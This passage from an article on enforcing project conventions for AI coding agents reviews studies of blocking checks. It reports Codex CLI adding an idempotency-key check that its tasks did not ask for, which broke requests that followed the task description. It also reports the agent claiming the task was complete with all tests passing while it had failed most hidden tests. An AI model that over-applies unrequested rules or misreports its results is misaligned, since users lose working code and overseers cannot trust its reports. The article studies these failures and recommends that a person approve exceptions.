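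Dhuri's clearest result concerns over-deference. The file required any request handler "that can be retried" to check an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends so that a repeated request takes effect only once. It also required agents to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the key check to parts of the service whose tasks didn't mention it, so requests that followed the task description failed. Its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

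In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing. Its own tests did pass, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. Those 11 steps come from only four projects, and Dhuri, who wrote the hidden tests, accepts that the file's wording supports Codex CLI's reading. The gate couldn't have prevented this failure, because the agent never made a forbidden request.

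### What automatic checks can't decide

Ordinary bug fixing provides better evidence on enforcement. *EviACT* (2026) ran one DeepSeek model on 300 bugs and compared two versions of the same checks, one where a failed check blocked the agent's next step and one where the agent only saw the result. Enforcement raised the share of bugs fixed from 72.7% to 81.0%. Going by the majority of three runs, the agent fixed 42 bugs only with enforcement and 11 only without it, so blocking may occasionally prevent a correct solution.

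Many project conventions are easy to check. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check instructions from conventions files and ran them on 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 projects. They were able to write scripts for most explicit instructions with effects visible in the code. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. A team could run similar scripts on its own commit history and write blocking checks for the rules that agents keep breaking.

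A check can confirm a fact about the code, but somebody still has to decide what the fact means.

| Rule | What a check can find | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch off certificate checks | Any use of `verify=False` | Whether a test server needs an exception |
| Let services crash | Whether the restart setting exists | Whether this service can safely stop halfway through a payment |
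| MD5 for cache keys | Where the code uses MD5 | Whether a protection depends on those keys |

The first rule is a good candidate for enforcement because exceptions are rare, a mistake can expose customers, and a person can approve the occasional test server. A check that banned MD5 everywhere would correctly block it in the virus-scan cache but would also block it needlessly for the thumbnails. As Dhuri points out, a gate also covers only the cases people anticipated when they wrote it, and nobody at the shop had anticipated the nightly job that bypassed the discount check.

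Enforcement also makes a bad rule harder to override. If a team with no supervisor installs a check that rejects every `try/except`, an agent that rightly adds one can't get its code accepted. The team should review the reason for a rule before automating it, and allow exceptions that a person approves.
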